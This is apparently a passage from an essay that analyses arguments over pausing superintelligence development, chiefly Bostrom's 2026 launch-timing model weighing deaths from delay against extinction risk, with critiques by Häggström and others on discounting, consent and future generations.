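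Pierson is certain that AI will contribute to a cure for cancer, but doubts it will happen soon. AI has made remarkable progress in mathematics and coding, where it can experiment freely and see exactly what happens. Cancer researchers have limited data, can't experiment freely on patients, and have to wait for clinical trials. Pierson also thinks medicine hasn't taken full advantage of existing AI, including AlphaFold and programs that match radiologists at reading many kinds of images. If she is right, governments could save lives during a pause by helping hospitals adopt proven tools.

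She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if its only result were a cure for cancer, but that society isn't ready for everything else. She points to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The company feared that people might use it to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic temporarily shut it down. In this case, building a stronger model quickly did little for cancer researchers, because neither the company nor the government had worked out how to release it safely.

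Pierson would accept a longer wait for medical advances if it gave society more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance and war, according to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026). Her essay shows that not everyone with the most to gain from medical AI wants it as fast as possible. But she can accept the risk of waiting only for herself. A patient who already has an incurable cancer might reasonably choose differently, and if AI could cure the disease sooner than Pierson expects, waiting would lead to more deaths than she thinks.

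## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of how long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the lives lost to delaying AI against the chance that AI kills everyone, from the standpoint of people alive today. He finds that they would often do best with a fairly short wait, even if the risk is high. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper came as a shock, because Bostrom had spent years arguing that preventing extinction should come first.

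### An operation for a fatal condition

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," because most people alive today will die within decades anyway. For the same reason, he thinks it is misleading to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as some writers do, since someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

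He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many years of better health. A more skilful surgeon might become available later, though the patient could die waiting.

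The paper takes the person-affecting view and counts only people who are already alive, not the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### Now or never

In the simplest version of the calculation, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, and that if it goes well, it will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07 percent of healthy people that age die each year in rich countries, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

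Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

More generally, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀).

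Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40 in the main example), and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. If people live for 60 more years, doubling the quality of each year raises the limit from 33 to 67 percent.

Bostrom has told critics that the 97 percent figure means only that average life expectancy would be higher, not that such a risk is acceptable. At that risk, the average is 42 years because it combines a 3 percent chance of living for 1,400 years with a 97 percent chance of dying now. Few people would choose that over 40 fairly safe years. They would also have better options than launching now or never.

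### Adding time

The next version lets the launch date vary. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed share *g* each year. If *g* is 10 percent, a 50 percent risk falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. In continuous time, the rate of decline is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *p*₀ is the initial risk.

Waiting a little longer has two benefits. It lowers the risk *p*, at a rate of *rp* a year, and each reduction is worth 1,400 years multiplied by its size. It also lets people live a bit longer before they face the gamble. The cost is that people die at the rate *m*₀ while they wait, and each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of 1,400 years. The benefits and the cost are equal when

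*rp* × 1,400 + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*) × 1,400.

Since *m*₁ is 1/1,400, this gives *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to that level, or immediately if it is already lower.

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the level is 18.6 percent, and a risk that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall to it. In the model, waiting that long raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although 21 percent of people now alive die during the wait. The table gives the best delay in years for other cases, calculated from the same formula.

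| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 99% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If a 50 percent risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting reduces it by half a percentage point, which is too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. If it falls by 99 percent a year, a year's wait leaves a risk of half a percent, and waiting longer would gain little. The longest delays come when the risk starts very high and progress is slow but still useful.

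Häggström correctly points out that in some cases the best choice is to launch immediately at a risk of 95 percent. In this model, that happens only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year. Waiting is the better choice for anyone who expects faster progress.

### A simpler check

The model's death rate is much higher than the real one. The model assumes that people have 40 years left on average and the same risk of dying every year, so 2.5 percent die each year. In reality, most deaths come late in life, and about 62 million of roughly 8.3 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year.

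If superintelligence would end all deaths if it worked, launching it a year later would lead to the deaths of up to 0.75 percent of the population. The delay saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, a reduction of about 0.4 points is enough.

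In the earlier case, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, which is well worth the delay. The yearly reduction drops below 0.75 points only when the risk falls below 7.5 percent, which takes 18 years.

Bostrom's formula gives a similar answer with a more realistic death rate. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so 1 percent a year is reasonable for the next two decades. At that rate, the best delay is about 17 years, compared with 9.4 years at Bostrom's rate. He chose a constant death rate for simplicity, but this choice makes waiting look considerably more harmful than it is.

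### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which makes most of a 1,400-year life count for very little. He also considers that life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer. The table shows the combined effect of discounting and a better life, again assuming a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

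| Quality of life after a successful launch | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

Discounting favours patience if life stays as good as it is now, because the main benefit is centuries away and the danger is close. It favours an earlier launch if life becomes much better, because someone who discounts the future dislikes waiting for the improvement. No improvement can justify launching however great the risk. Even if life became infinitely better, the best delay with a 3 percent discount rate would be 3.6 years, since people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

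Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying now. Bostrom accounts for this by treating each additional year as worth a little less than the one before, using a typical value from health economics. In the case where life becomes twice as good, this lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to about 8.4.

These versions still treat everyone as having the same prospects. If people chose their own dates using Bostrom's basic formula, someone with 10 years left to live would wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left would wait almost 13 years. People with a poor quality of life also have less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should favour an earlier launch. He thinks people in poor countries probably have fewer years left than people in rich ones, even though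 they are younger on average.

Bostrom rejects the view that 70 years or so make a full life and that living longer adds little. On that view, the young would have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old could gain from a successful one. He objects that the frailty and loneliness that often make old age unattractive would no longer apply after a successful launch. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

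### Fast to the capability, then a pause

In the models so far, safety research proceeds at a steady rate and developers could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into two periods. In the first, nobody can build superintelligence yet, so researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, developers have a system they could launch but hold it back.

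Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second period, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for some weeks or months, then at 25 percent a year for about another year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent a year for several years, and eventually to 2 percent.

Suppose the first burst of progress lasts four months, the next stage lasts a year, and the system starts with a 50 percent risk. The risk falls to about 33 percent after four months and 25 percent after sixteen months. If progress then slows to 5 percent a year, waiting another year lowers the risk by only 1.25 percentage points. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the best choice in the model is to launch at sixteen months.

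In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even make sense to hurry through the first period to reach the second, when each month of safety work achieves more. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one result, developers launch 1.3 years from now, whereas just building the system would otherwise have taken them five years.

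The advice depends heavily on his guess about when safety research works best. The guess is plausible, and Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking a pause would achieve more now than in 2023. But if the difficult problems take decades of basic research, hurrying towards a dangerous system uses up time that researchers need. The short pauses also depend on the high death rate. In the example above, a reduction of 1.25 points still exceeds the 0.75 percent of people who actually die in a year, so a planner who only counted deaths would wait several more years.

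Hurrying also works only if someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom observes that any lead is now a matter of months, so the leader may not be able to pause without losing it, which is the problem he described in 2017.

In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. At first they treat seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the current risk. Just before the first test, their average estimate of the risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers it to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent.

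Developers in this version do best with a rule instead of a fixed launch date. They launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. A pass is weak evidence of safety, since a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge would let the results change their decision.

### How a pause could do harm

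All these calculations assume that somebody can pick a date and keep to it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that real attempts to delay AI could go wrong. For example, if a pause comes too early and achieves nothing, people may refuse a later one that would have helped. If campaigners demand a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, people may take their next warning less seriously.

A pause might also push research to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. If it exempts national security, it could shift work from companies to militaries, which would be less open and focus more on weapons. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI makes a sudden, dangerous advance when it ends.

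A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge will usually not be very old or very sick, so they will have a personal interest in waiting. When the pause is due to end, a new group with the same interest may extend it. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one developer or international body controlled the decision.

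The dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A worldwide ban, like the one in MIRI's proposed treaty, could avoid some of those problems if inspectors enforced it well, but would be more likely to last too long. He also considers a narrower agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

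His list shows that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and several are also possible without a pause. For example, developers are already racing, and armies already want AI. He also mentions that a campaign for a pause could have benefits even if it fails, such as more money for safety research.

### Future generations

The most common objection to the paper is that it leaves out people who might be born in the future. On an impersonal view, which counts them too, extinction is far worse than the deaths of 8 billion people because it also prevents all later generations.

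Bostrom's own earlier work shows how much it matters whether future people count. Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. A year's delay would lose at most about 62 million lives. By that estimate, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by even a millionth of a percentage point. When only living people count, the reduction must be 0.75 percentage points, about a million times larger.

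Waiting is risky even on the impersonal view, because a war or an engineered disease could destroy civilisation before superintelligence arrives to help prevent it. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed that danger against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also concluded that selfish developers who want to survive should accept even bigger risks, so a safety technique might lead them to launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

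Bostrom has replied to critics that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated ethical view, so its implications are worth working out. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but left it out because the paper was already long. He argues that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on present needs than on the distant future.

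That is a fair description of governments, but caring less about future generations is different from not caring at all. Even a modest concern for them changes the result a lot. In the case with a 9.4-year delay, suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to improve humanity's chances of survival. They could then wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 6 percent.

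The opposite extreme is also hard to accept. If possible future people count as much as living ones and there may be trillions of them, the interests of everyone alive today barely affect the decision. Häggström objected to this in a 2016 book, writing that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's claim about tiny risk reductions literally, and he feels the same about the new paper.

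### Consent and other people's values

The paper doesn't discuss whether the world should agree to superintelligence before someone launches it, even though a surgeon normally asks the patient before operating. Häggström calls this omission shockingly elitist. He thinks a developer should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, because that would amount to a complete ban.

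A halt would also affect people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who might gladly take the risk of a launch. Requiring consent is therefore a problem for both sides. But the case for asking first is stronger for a launch than for a temporary pause, because extinction can't be undone, while a government can end a pause if people change their minds.

Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of extinction in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, wouldn't name even 1 percent and would think the question was crazy. Dismissing that answer on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests would be paternalistic.

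Bostrom considers people's concern for one another. An old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of a parent. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But a wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out, because hardly anyone wants humanity to end.

The formulas also give the same weight to some very different outcomes. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people who die, so a 20 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of one person in five. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. The 20 percent gamble seems worse in one respect, because if it fails, nobody is left to have descendants.

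Bostrom has answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This distinction between doing harm and allowing it may excuse a government that declines to intervene, but it is a weaker excuse for the developer, because launching a system that might kill everyone is an act.

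### The 1,400 years

The result depends more on how long people would live if the launch succeeds than on the exact risk. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately if success brings 1,400 years of life. If it brings only 60, the best delay is about 74 years, by which time most people now alive would be dead. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years if success brings 1,400 years of life and 19.5 if it brings 60.

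Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious assumption, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections or find more radical ways to extend life. But he assumes that the benefits would reach everyone at once, leaving aside the possibility that the citizens of the leading country or the people behind the launch would benefit more than others. If the treatments went mainly to the rich, the poor would face the same risk of extinction for a much smaller gain, and his argument based on giving priority to the worst off would be much weaker.

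He also assigns a positive value to life after a successful launch, so the model can't represent a future in which people survive but wish they hadn't, such as one under a permanent tyranny that controls the AI. Including that possibility would favour more caution.

Fewer people would also die during a wait if there were another way to extend life. Suppose people learned that ordinary medicine would cut deaths from ageing by 90 percent within five years. Bostrom writes that it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live that long. No more people would die during that 50-year wait than during a wait of less than ten years at present death rates. He models this case but doesn't estimate how likely it is. The medical evidence so far doesn't show that such a breakthrough is close, though specialised AI could help produce one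 during a pause.

### Which pauses the paper supports

Häggström reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that the paper only explores what follows from a particular ethical view.

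The charge is only partly fair, because Bostrom states the restriction to existing people in the title, the abstract and the conclusion. But the argument is easy to repeat without its qualifications. For example, wolajacy opposed a pause now with nearly the same line, that everyone will die if nobody builds superintelligence.

Bostrom himself is more favourable to pauses than that. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and his models often include a pause just before launch. In a November 2026 interview, he backed targeted safety pauses. Someone who accepts the whole paper could therefore oppose a twenty-year ban but support a one-year pause to study a system that was almost ready.

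The paper also can't establish that a pause is unethical just by showing that living people would gain from a launch. It compares what they can expect to gain with what they can expect to lose, which is separate from the moral question of whether a company may impose that gamble on people who haven't agreed to it, or on the generations that might never exist.

Even for living people, the answer depends on how dangerous the system is and how quickly more time would make it safer, and nobody knows either number well. A pause may lower the risk by several percentage points a year if it stops dangerous training but lets safety researchers keep working, though it may not lower the risk at all if the same training moves to a secret laboratory.
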